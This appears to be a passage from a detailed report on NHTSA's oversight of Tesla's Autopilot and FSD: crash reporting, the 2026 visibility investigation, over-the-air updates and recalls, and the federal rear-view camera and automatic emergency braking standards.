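NHTSA received the reports that prompted this investigation because of its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system or a Level 2 system soon after learning of them. Before the order, NHTSA heard about such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

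NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Multiple companies no longer each have to report the same crash, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly statement saying so. The agency also dropped types of crashes that it had seldom followed up on, though most of those reportable before still are. If a car has an automated driving system, a crash must be reported when a vehicle needs towing, NHTSA explained in a 2026 paperwork statement. For a Level 2 car, the tow alone does not trigger a report.

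From June through December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. The totals can't be used to compare the safety of the two technologies, because they don't include miles driven and the two groups have different reporting triggers. Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. The reports are more useful as leads. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

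By October 2025 NHTSA was auditing Tesla's crash reporting because the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. The order required Tesla to report crashes within one or five days of learning about them, depending on the crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 potentially late reports, including one about a crash in the visibility investigation. According to preliminary information, communication faults in the cars may have caused some of the delays. The agency asked Tesla for a history of system outages and asked whether it had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed.

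The public sees less than NHTSA does. *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a guide by the law firm Buchalter to an earlier version of the order, lists three items in a report that companies could claim as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Anyone studying the effect of a sensor change would need all three. Without the version, an outsider can't sort Tesla crashes by the sensors or software the cars were using.

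Tesla was still redacting crash reports in fall 2026. Lambert (2026) had begun following such cases for Electrek in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) then described a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the company had redacted its report. Hill and Parkinson (2026) encountered redactions again in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. "Engaged" can refer to either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler package, and it does not establish that either one caused the crash.

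NHTSA is drafting a rule that would write the reporting requirements into its regulations.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. Several concern the sensor change or how the car behaves when its cameras cannot see. The table draws on NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and gives the deadlines after an August extension.

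| Request | What Tesla must supply | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Messages, test records and technical papers connected with the document "Radar Saves Us" | September 23 |
| 5 | Tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 move to cameras alone, and any comparisons between versions | September 23 |
| 6 | The role of cameras and other sensors in each version from 2020 through 2026 | August 12 |
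| 8 | How far each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed | August 12 |
| 9 | The software version, visibility alerts and impact speed in each crash | September 23 |
| 14 | The reasons for each change to the visibility alerts | August 12 |

Request 6 covers the period starting in 2020, the last full year in which Tesla fitted radar to all these models, so a complete answer would explain what the radar contributed. Request 8 applies to any hardware Tesla names in that answer. If Tesla names radar, it must give the radar's range in fog as well as the cameras'. If it never measured performance in those conditions, it must supply comparable tests or explain in detail what difference it would expect.

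Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" in response to an earlier request. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency asked who at Tesla had discussed the document, why Tesla had produced it, which tests supported it, and how it related to those design changes.

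The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. The document's title makes that a reasonable guess, but it would fit equally well with a proposal that Tesla's engineers later rejected, or a set of cases where radar helped that leaves out those where it caused false braking. The supporting test records would help settle this, which is presumably why NHTSA wants them.

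In 2024 Tesla changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for any study of how this affected drivers' ability to notice that they had to intervene. A driver who is looking away from the screen will miss a silent alert, though there could be a good reason to remove the chime, since frequent chimes can teach people to ignore them.

NHTSA also quoted 15 public statements by Tesla or Elon Musk and asked whether each one implied that the system is more capable than it is. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk had posted that it "can operate in all conditions". These claims matter to a defect case because a Level 2 system relies on the driver to know when to take over. NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD or that they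 were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

Tesla must state whether it intends to file a safety recall for each past update related to the alleged defect and, if not, explain why. It must also describe any relevant changes it may put into new cars or send to existing ones within the next 120 days. This gives NHTSA a form of advance notice, but only within this investigation, and Tesla can release the software without waiting for an answer. The maximum penalty for an incomplete response, adjusted for inflation, is now $27,874 a day, up to a total of about $139 million.

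Tesla asked for more time on August 5. The next day NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the answers to September 23, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on testing before and after 2021 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The rest were still due on August 12. In early December 2026 the memo still appeared to be the latest public document in the case, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA seemed to have published any of the answers. Under NHTSA's 18-month target, the engineering analysis should finish by September 2027.

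### The dispute over radar, and what the evidence can show

Tesla's argument for using only cameras is about conflicting sensor readings. A conventional automotive radar measures distance and relative speed well, even in fog. It is much worse at locating objects precisely, so an overhead sign or a car parked beside the road can look like an obstacle in the lane. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose which to rely on.

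Musk made this case in private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, writing that a car with cameras alone would probably be safer than one with both cameras and radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said that no such radar existed. Tesla has since worked on the cameras' weaknesses. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the effect of glare. Reading the camera sensor more directly may recover detail from an overly bright scene, but it cannot restore light that dust blocks before it reaches the lens.

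Lambert replied to Musk that high-definition radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek adds that such radars are now common, so the reason Musk gave no longer holds. Some of Tesla's own engineers reportedly warned him before the change that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. The critics' basic argument is that radar and cameras tend to fail in different conditions, so a car with both is less likely to lose sight of the road altogether.

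Lambert overstates Musk's view, though, when he writes that Musk "privately admitted" radar with cameras is safer. Musk said this about a high-resolution radar that Tesla did not have, and he said the opposite about the radar Tesla was installing.

The phantom-braking case gives some support to each side. Complaints about needless slowdowns grew within months of radar's removal, and NHTSA found some data that matched the timing of the change. If radar had mainly been a source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced these slowdowns, so the increase is evidence against Musk's prediction, at least for the first camera-only software that Tesla shipped. But reports then almost disappeared in cars that never got a radar back, which suggests that the fault lay more in immature software than in the lack of radar.

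The visibility investigation offers no before-and-after comparison of FSD with and without radar. It includes older cars that Tesla built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying only on cameras, even in those cars. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in poor visibility for cars whose software did and did not use radar, with the rest of the system much the same. But Tesla also changed the software when it dropped the radar, and sent the new detection system to cars already on the road. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. That mileage could be used to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but it would not show how many of the miles were in fog or glare, or how often drivers had sensibly switched the system off.

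Radar might have helped in some of the crashes. It can detect a vehicle ahead through dust or against a low sun, and FSD lost track of such a vehicle in several of them. Whether the car would then have braked depends on how the software treated the radar signal. Software designed to avoid phantom braking may ignore a stationary object that the cameras don't confirm. Tesla's test results from before and after 2021 are the most promising evidence on this point, if the company tested in poor visibility and kept the records.

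NHTSA can decide the case without settling the argument about radar, because it defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The agency could find that this failure poses an unreasonable risk even if radar would have prevented none of the nine crashes. Tesla could then try to fix the problem with better detection and earlier alerts. Proof that radar detects objects farther away in fog than cameras do would not by itself establish a defect, because the law does not require a manufacturer to use the best sensor available.

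## Over-the-air updates: when new software is a recall

Tesla was free to change the software in its customers' cars while NHTSA investigated the phantom braking and the crashes in poor visibility. No federal agency approves an over-the-air update before a manufacturer sends it out, although some updates in Europe need approval first. American manufacturers have two main duties. They may not disable equipment that a federal safety standard requires, and they must file a recall if an update fixes a safety defect.

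### What an update does to a certified car

The manufacturer certifies a car as delivered, so software sent to a customer's car later does not make the certificate false, and the manufacturer does not issue a new one. An unsold car must comply on the day of sale, whatever software it has by then.

Section 30122 of the U.S. Code forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to knowingly "make inoperative" any part of a device or design element installed to comply with a safety standard, unless they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle in that state except for testing during a repair. The rule applies to software as well as hardware. For example, FMVSS No. 126 requires electronic stability control, so a manufacturer that permanently switched it off by update would break the rule, as would a mechanic who cut its wires.

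No standard requires lane centering or FSD. Tesla can therefore restrict, rewrite or remove these features without breaching section 30122, and the law on safety defects matters much more.

In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how that law applies to software. The agency regards software installed in a vehicle as motor vehicle equipment. Any unreasonable risk the software creates is a defect "compelling a recall", whether or not the software has a safety purpose. NHTSA noted that an update can substantially alter how a car brakes, steers or accelerates. Failing to provide an update can also lead to a recall, if the software is left insecure and a safety risk results.

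The bulletin is not legally binding. NHTSA said it would consider a hazard's severity and frequency, which part is involved, and whether engineers know the cause. It also warned that a semi-autonomous system could be unreasonably dangerous if it doesn't adequately account for distracted drivers who have to retake control. Tesla recalled Autopilot seven years later over much the same problem.

In the same month, NHTSA proposed asking manufacturers for a voluntary safety assessment at least four months before they began road-testing a new Level 2 or automated system. An update that added a capability, such as extending driverless operation from traffic jams to fast highways, would have counted as a new system, but an incremental change to hardware or software would not. Removing a radar without adding any capability would therefore probably not have called for an assessment. NHTSA replaced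 the policy in 2017.

### The October 2021 letter

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The Associated Press reported that the investigation covered 765,000 cars and that the crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some cars an update to help Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed.

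On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice with any update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk". The agency asked which incidents had prompted Tesla's update and whether it would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal basis.

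If Tesla's analysis showed that the update would have prevented most of the crashes, the company would have had trouble describing the older software as merely less refined. But that alone would not prove a defect, because a new feature can prevent crashes that the older car was never unreasonably likely to have.

Tesla had until November 1 to reply. Its reply does not appear to be public, so its legal argument is unknown. Tesla's later Autopilot recall covered all earlier versions of the steering feature, including those with the emergency-light update.

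### A faulty update and a recall within a week

Eleven days after NHTSA's letter, Tesla sent an update that made some cars brake for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the form a manufacturer files to report a defect, contains a day-by-day account.

Tesla released the software late on Saturday, October 23, to drivers testing an early version of FSD. The driving computer in these cars has two chips, and one sleeps while the car is parked in certain modes. When the car woke, the chips could lose contact with each other, and the neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently. They could assign another vehicle a negative velocity, which presumably made it seem to approach the car. The car might then sound a false collision warning or apply its emergency brakes.

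Reports from drivers reached Tesla the next morning. Within hours the company canceled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. In cars that had installed it, Tesla switched off collision warning and automatic braking, restored older software, or did both. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and found the cause. They tested a corrected version overnight, and on Monday Tesla began sending it out and turning the two features back on. The company decided on Tuesday to issue a recall and filed the recall report on Friday.

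The recall covered 11,704 cars, and all but 17 already had the corrected software when Tesla filed. A later entry on a recall-tracking site, *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake*, gives the total as 11,728 and the completion rate as 100 percent. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla needed no approval for the faulty software, for switching off automatic braking or for the correction. If approval had been required, examiners might have caught the fault, but only if they had happened to test a car that had just come out of one of those parked modes. The requirement might also have delayed the correction. Switching off the two features did not breach section 30122, because no federal standard required either in 2021.

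### Two recalls that NHTSA asked for

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it was concerned about how FSD Beta, the test version of FSD, behaved in four situations, and asked for a recall. The software could drive through an intersection on a yellow light that was about to turn red, or stop too briefly at a stop sign when the intersection looked clear. It could also respond poorly to a change in the speed limit, or leave a turn-only lane to go straight.

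Tesla discussed possible software changes with the agency and decided on February 7 to recall the cars, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), filed on February 15, covers 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were waiting to install it. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It planned to send out another update as the remedy in the following weeks.

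Fortune (2023) reported that Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned whether NHTSA would require tests of the new software before Tesla released it. NHTSA answered that it works closely with manufacturers on their remedies "to ensure adequacy". The agency can press for changes, but the manufacturer can release the remedy without its approval. According to the recall-tracking page *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, 96.5 percent of the recalled cars have received the new software.

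The Autopilot recall grew out of the emergency-vehicle investigation, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. The agency studied 956 crashes, according to the closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). It set aside 489 because, for example, the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
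- In 111, the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road.
- In 145, the car left the road where the tires had little grip, such as on a wet surface.

Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence in the system but did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The agency saw the pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, so it was not limited to one sensor configuration.

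Tesla and NHTSA met several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023. On December 5 Tesla decided to recall the cars, again without agreeing with the agency's analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed a week later, covers 2,031,220 vehicles built since October 2012. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk. If they then override the steering by accident, the cruise control switches off as well, and the car slows enough for them to notice.
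- Away from highways, the system checks the driver's attention more strictly as the car approaches traffic controls.
- It also monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose the use of Autopilot for a week.
- The Model 3 and Model Y display attention warnings in larger type and higher on the screen.

Tesla planned to begin sending the update on or shortly after the day it filed the recall. By January 2026 it had remedied 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention.

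### The investigation into the Autopilot remedy

NHTSA and Tesla spent weeks discussing the remedy before Tesla released it. Four months after the release, on April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of the steering. Those numbers alone do not show that the remedy failed, because nobody could expect it to prevent every crash. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot on, by month before the recall and by week afterwards, with separate figures for cars with and without the remedy. It could then compare crash rates, though owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

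Tests at the agency's research center provided more direct evidence. With the camera obscured (presumably the cabin camera that watches the driver), testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

Tesla left the single-pull setting off by default in cars that received the remedy by update, so owners had to find it in a menu. Drivers could also turn it on or off while the car was moving. Unlike a part fitted by a mechanic, a software remedy is something the manufacturer can alter in the next release. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot.

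The agency also asked about two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall, one meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Both dealt with conditions that NHTSA had raised with Tesla before the recall. NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), said the agency would consider why Tesla had not included these updates in the recall. It asked how many crashes Tesla had expected each update to prevent, how many each had prevented, and why Tesla did not consider a recall necessary.

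NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query. If it is still open in December 2026, it has lasted more than 31 months, against the agency's target of eight. If NHTSA decides the remedy is inadequate, it can hold a hearing under section 30120 and order Tesla to do more.

### Six updates to Smart Summon and no recall

Actually Smart Summon is a newer version of the feature that Tesla temporarily left out of some camera-only cars in 2021. The user controls it with a phone app. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24033, on January 6, 2025, after reports of crashes. The case covered about 2,585,000 cars, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes but no injuries. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighboring vehicles and short bollards.

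In two of the crashes, snow had partly or fully blocked the front cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The users could have seen the blocked camera view in the app, but they did not stop the car.

On January 15, nine days after the investigation opened, Tesla released two updates to improve the detection of blocked cameras, and it released two more by the end of the month. In February it improved the software's response to moving gates, and in November it added object detection from a second neural network. NHTSA closed the case on April 3, 2026, citing the low number and severity of the incidents. Only a fraction of 1 percent of the millions of Summon sessions had led to an incident. Tesla filed no recall, and NHTSA added its usual caution that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists.

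The recall of October 2021 followed no known crashes, so the different outcome here probably reflects the harm that each fault could do. A car that brakes hard for no reason in fast traffic can cause a serious rear-end collision, while a car that creeps into a bollard usually damages only itself. But software that fails to detect snow on its cameras could also fail to detect a child. NHTSA relied on a record without injuries, which may be partly due to luck and to where people use the feature.

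### Improvement or remedy

The same new code can be either a recall remedy or an improvement, depending on the software it replaces. The manufacturer must file a recall if the old software posed an unreasonable risk or the car failed to meet a federal standard. If the old software was reasonably safe, the update is an improvement, even if it prevents some crashes.

The manufacturer is the first to decide whether an update is a recall. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, advised manufacturers in a Bloomberg Law article to document their reasons each time and to consider filing a recall when in doubt. A company that wrongly calls an update an improvement rather than a recall risks an investigation and penalties. NHTSA can ask for a recall, as it did with FSD Beta, and can ultimately order one. The new software may already be in most of the cars before the agency starts asking about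 it.

A manufacturer may also file the recall long after it has sent out the fix. In some of Tesla's 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could damage the steering electronics and leave the driver without power steering. Tesla began sending out software to address this in October 2023, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News reported in *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026). NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on February 1, 2024, according to the list *NHTSA Investigations*. Tesla did not file a recall until February 2025, about 16 months after the first cars received the software. If Tesla knew in 2023 that it was fixing a safety defect, it filed far too late. But it may have concluded only later that the risk was unreasonable, and the published accounts do not establish what it knew. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported.

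| Case | Cars | When the fix went out | Recall filed | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False emergency braking (21V-846) | 11,704 | October 25, 2021 | October 29, 2021 | Complete |
| FSD Beta (23V-085) | 362,758 | Planned for the weeks after filing | February 15, 2023 | 96.5 percent complete |
| Autopilot (23V-838) | 2,031,220 | From about December 12, 2023 | December 12, 2023 | 98.8 percent complete; recall query apparently open |
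| Power steering | About 376,000 | From October 2023 | February 2025 | Investigation closed in June 2026 |
| Actually Smart Summon | About 2,585,000 | January to November 2025 | None | Investigation closed in April 2026 |

Even when every car already has the fix, a manufacturer that files a recall must describe the fault in a public report and tell NHTSA how many cars it has remedied. With an ordinary update, the public may learn only what the manufacturer chooses to put in its release notes.

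Manufacturers may not agree on when they have to write to owners. Raviv wrote that they must send a letter by first-class mail even if the update has already fixed the car. But in a recall of 25 cars, Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it would send no letters, because every car had installed the remedy before the 60-day deadline and the Safety Act did not require a letter in that case. In October 2021, Tesla had planned to write to owners even though nearly all the affected cars already had the correction.

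Over-the-air recalls are becoming more common. Raviv counted five in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those in 2024 covered about 6.8 million vehicles, nearly a quarter of all those recalled that year. Many more cars can now receive updates, so the increase does not mean that software has become more dangerous. The main safety benefit is speed. Recalls that require a workshop visit normally leave many cars unrepaired, whereas Tesla had remedied about 90 percent of the cars in the Autopilot recall by May 2024.

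### Switching off the radar in a car already sold

Suppose someone bought a Model 3 with radar in 2020, and a later update makes the software ignore the radar. By 2023, when it issued its service bulletin, Tesla had made this kind of change to Model S cars already on the road, but the date for each model is unclear. If Tesla's answers to NHTSA's July 2026 questions become public, they should contain more exact dates.

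The update does not affect the certificate. Tesla certified the car at delivery in 2020, and no federal standard required a forward radar or the driver-assistance features that used it.

Section 30122 does not prevent the update either. The update effectively disables the radar, but Tesla did not install the radar to comply with a federal standard. The answer could be different for a future car that uses radar to meet the federal standard for automatic braking. Even then, the manufacturer could probably switch the radar off if the car still met the standard with cameras alone.

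The defect rules do apply. If the car now brakes for shadows or fails to detect traffic in fog, and the risk is unreasonable, Tesla must recall it. A decline in performance would be evidence of a defect but not proof, since a system can get slightly worse and still be reasonably safe. The best evidence would come from comparing the same cars before and after the update, because the brakes, camera positions and usually the driver would stay the same.

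Switching off the radar could also be a remedy for a defect, if Musk was right that radar made the combined signal worse. Tesla would have had to file a recall when it sent the update if the older software had braked for overhead signs so often that it was unreasonably dangerous, but could have sent the same update as an improvement, without notifying NHTSA, if the false braking was only a nuisance. Tesla would decide first which it was, and to order a recall NHTSA would have to show that the software with radar had been defective.

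## Rear-view cameras and automatic braking: sensors that a federal standard covers

Tesla could leave out the forward radar in 2021 because no federal standard then covered anything the radar did. Two standards do depend on a car's sensors. FMVSS No. 111 requires new cars to show the driver an image of the area behind the car when it is in reverse. FMVSS No. 127 will require automatic emergency braking in cars built from September 2029, or from September 2031 if NHTSA adopts the delay it proposed in November 2026. If a manufacturer changes a camera, computer or software and the car then fails one of these standards, the manufacturer must recall the car for noncompliance, even if nobody can show that the change made it dangerous.

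### The picture behind the car

When NHTSA adopted the rear-view requirement in 2014, drivers were killing about 210 people and injuring 15,000 a year by reversing over them, according to Safety+Health's *New passenger cars, other vehicles must have rear visibility systems by 2018*. Since May 2018 the requirement has applied to all new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded.

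The driver must be able to see a zone behind the vehicle about 10 feet wide and 20 feet long. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility* describes how a tester checks this with seven upright cylinders, each 0.8 meters tall, about the height of a toddler. Two stand 0.3 meters behind the bumper, two about 3 meters back, and three about 6 meters back. The screen must show the five farther cylinders in full and at least a 150-millimeter-wide strip of each of the nearest two. The farthest three must also have an average apparent width of at least 5 minutes of arc from the driver's eye, which is a little under a millimeter on a screen 60 centimeters away.

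The rear-view image must appear within 2.0 seconds of the driver selecting reverse. The test starts with the system switched off. The tester opens and closes the driver's door, starts the car, and selects reverse between 4 and 6 seconds after opening the door. In the hardest case, the tester selects reverse at 4 seconds, so the car has 6 seconds from the opening of the door to start its computer and display the image. A software update that slowed the computer's start could make a car fail this test even with the same camera and screen.

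The standard requires a visual image of the area directly behind the car, detected by a "single source", but its requirements for the image don't mention cameras. When NHTSA (2010) proposed the rule, it specified the area that the driver must be able to see and noted that only one available technology seemed able to comply in the near term. A manufacturer can switch to a different camera, lens or computer as long as the image still meets the requirements. It can't rely on ultrasonic sensors that beep near an obstacle, because they don't produce an image. Tesla's removal of ultrasonic sensors in 2022 therefore didn't affect compliance with this standard, but removing the rear camera would have.

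### A computer failure that became a noncompliance

On November 21, 2024, Tesla began to notice that it was replacing more car computers than before. Its engineers found that a reverse current could short a power component on the computer's circuit board when the car powered up, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025). The failure depended on a particular sequence of software and hardware configurations, and cold weather made it more likely. If the board shorted, the screen was blank when the car was in reverse.

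Tesla recalled 239,382 cars from model years 2023 to 2025 across its four main models, and estimated that about 2 percent had the fault. It had received 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, but knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla began installing software with a different power-up sequence in new cars on December 16 and sending it to customers about two days later, before it decided on December 27 to recall the cars. NHTSA recorded the filing on January 6, 2025, the fifth working day after that decision and the last day allowed if the deadline was counted from it. The new software can prevent a short circuit but can't repair a board that has already failed, so Tesla also promised to replace the computer in any car whose data showed signs of the fault.

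Electrek pointed out that the whole computer failed and that Tesla's filing mentioned only the rear-view image because that was the noncompliant part. *Tesla Recalls 240,000 Vehicles Due to Computer Failure* (Hope, 2025) describes owners' reports of trouble with windshield wipers, automatic lights and navigation as well. Electrek's criticism describes the fault fairly, but the narrow filing follows from the law. The blank screen alone required a recall, so nobody had to establish how dangerous the other failures were.

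Tesla noted in the recall report that a driver with a blank screen could still reverse by looking over a shoulder and using the mirrors. That might have supported a request to excuse the fault as inconsequential, but it doesn't make the car compliant. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), states that the cars "fail to conform" to the standard.

### What the braking standard requires

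In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS No. 127 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Congress had ordered such a rule in 2021. The standard covers cars and light trucks up to the same 10,000-pound limit. It requires forward collision warning and the two braking functions, which are three of the four features that lost their check marks in 2021. The fourth, lane departure warning, remains voluntary.

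The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires automatic braking to work at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, with an upper limit of about 45 mph for pedestrians. The car must warn the driver with a sound and a red symbol, and then brake by itself if a collision is imminent.

On the test track the top speeds are lower, but the car must avoid touching the target at all. These are the speeds for the tests with a vehicle ahead, all in daylight:

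| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car when it brakes by itself | Speed when the driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Moving at 12 mph | 25 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Braking from the same speed as the tested car | 31 or 50 mph | 31 or 50 mph |

NHTSA may choose any speed within a range, so a manufacturer can't tune its software to a few published values. In the last situation, the agency can also set the gap between the vehicles anywhere from 12 to 40 meters and choose how hard the front vehicle brakes. In tests where the driver also brakes, braking begins about one second after the warning.

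The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, and in one test other vehicles hide the mannequin at first. NHTSA can test in daylight or in the dark. In the dark tests, ambient light can be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the braking has to work with low beams and, separately, with high beams. NHTSA emphasized darkness because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

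The standard also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. In both tests, the car's automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to any braking by the driver. The plate is especially hard for radar because flat steel in the road can return a strong echo, while the tests in the dark are harder for cameras.

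The automatic braking system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including poor performance caused only by a blocked sensor, and turn on a warning light when it finds one. Manufacturers may not give ordinary drivers a switch meant to turn the system off. They may let it shut down in some situations where it might not work safely, such as when the driver selects a towing mode, and may install a secure off switch in police vehicles.

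### Why a car can pass without radar

Like the rear-view standard, FMVSS No. 127 sets performance requirements and lets the manufacturer choose the sensors. NHTSA described automatic braking as a system that "uses various sensor technologies". It also specified how the test targets must appear in visible and near-infrared light and how strongly they must reflect radar, so that different kinds of sensors can recognize them.

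In its final rule, NHTSA estimated that manufacturers would add radar as a second sensor to 5 percent of new vehicles. Its 2023 proposal had assumed that new software would be enough for every car, but commenters replied that some would need more hardware. The agency put the total cost at about $354 million a year, including about $72 million for the added radar. Manufacturers whose cameras can pass every test do not have to add radar, and any car that hits the mannequin fails, whichever sensors it has.

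### The industry's objections

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The petitioners included Toyota, Volkswagen, the small carmaker Glickenhaus and the technology supplier Autotalks (NHTSA, 2025). The agency answered in November 2024 with a second notice, also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It clarified the warning-signal requirements and corrected the hidden-pedestrian test, but rejected the other requests and kept the 2029 date.

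John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called this "a disastrous decision". He said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

His point about safety has some merit because automatic braking was already common. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so, including on heavy pickups and vans. But the promise covered only low-speed braking, and NHTSA had found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. The agency expected the tougher standard to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. It also doubted that ratings alone would get automatic braking into all vehicles, since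 only about 70 percent of vehicles had rear-view systems or electronic stability control while NCAP was promoting them.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost between $550,000 and $680,000 for each equivalent life saved, far less than the $11.6 million that the Department of Transportation uses as the value of preventing a death. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be well below that value. The estimate assumes that most cars need only software, so the cost would rise if many more needed a new sensor.

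Bozzella's warning about frustrated drivers presumably refers to cars that brake or sound alarms too readily. NHTSA addressed this with the false-activation tests, but two situations on a track can't represent everything that might trigger a false activation. The agency now seems less sure that it settled the problem, because it has asked manufacturers for data on false braking and the danger it creates.

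Manufacturers have won their largest concession on timing. In 2023 NHTSA proposed giving them three years to meet most of the requirements and four for the most difficult pedestrian tests. After they objected, it allowed five years for all the requirements. It still insisted that the required performance was practicable, because many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided hitting the target in its research, even at speeds above those in the ratings tests of the time.

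### Litigation and a proposed delay

On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the standard. Three days later the new Trump administration ordered a freeze on regulations, and NHTSA postponed the November 2024 amendments from January 27 to March 20. In February the court agreed to suspend the case while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. As Harris and colleagues explained, neither the freeze nor the lawsuit changed the 2029 compliance date. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

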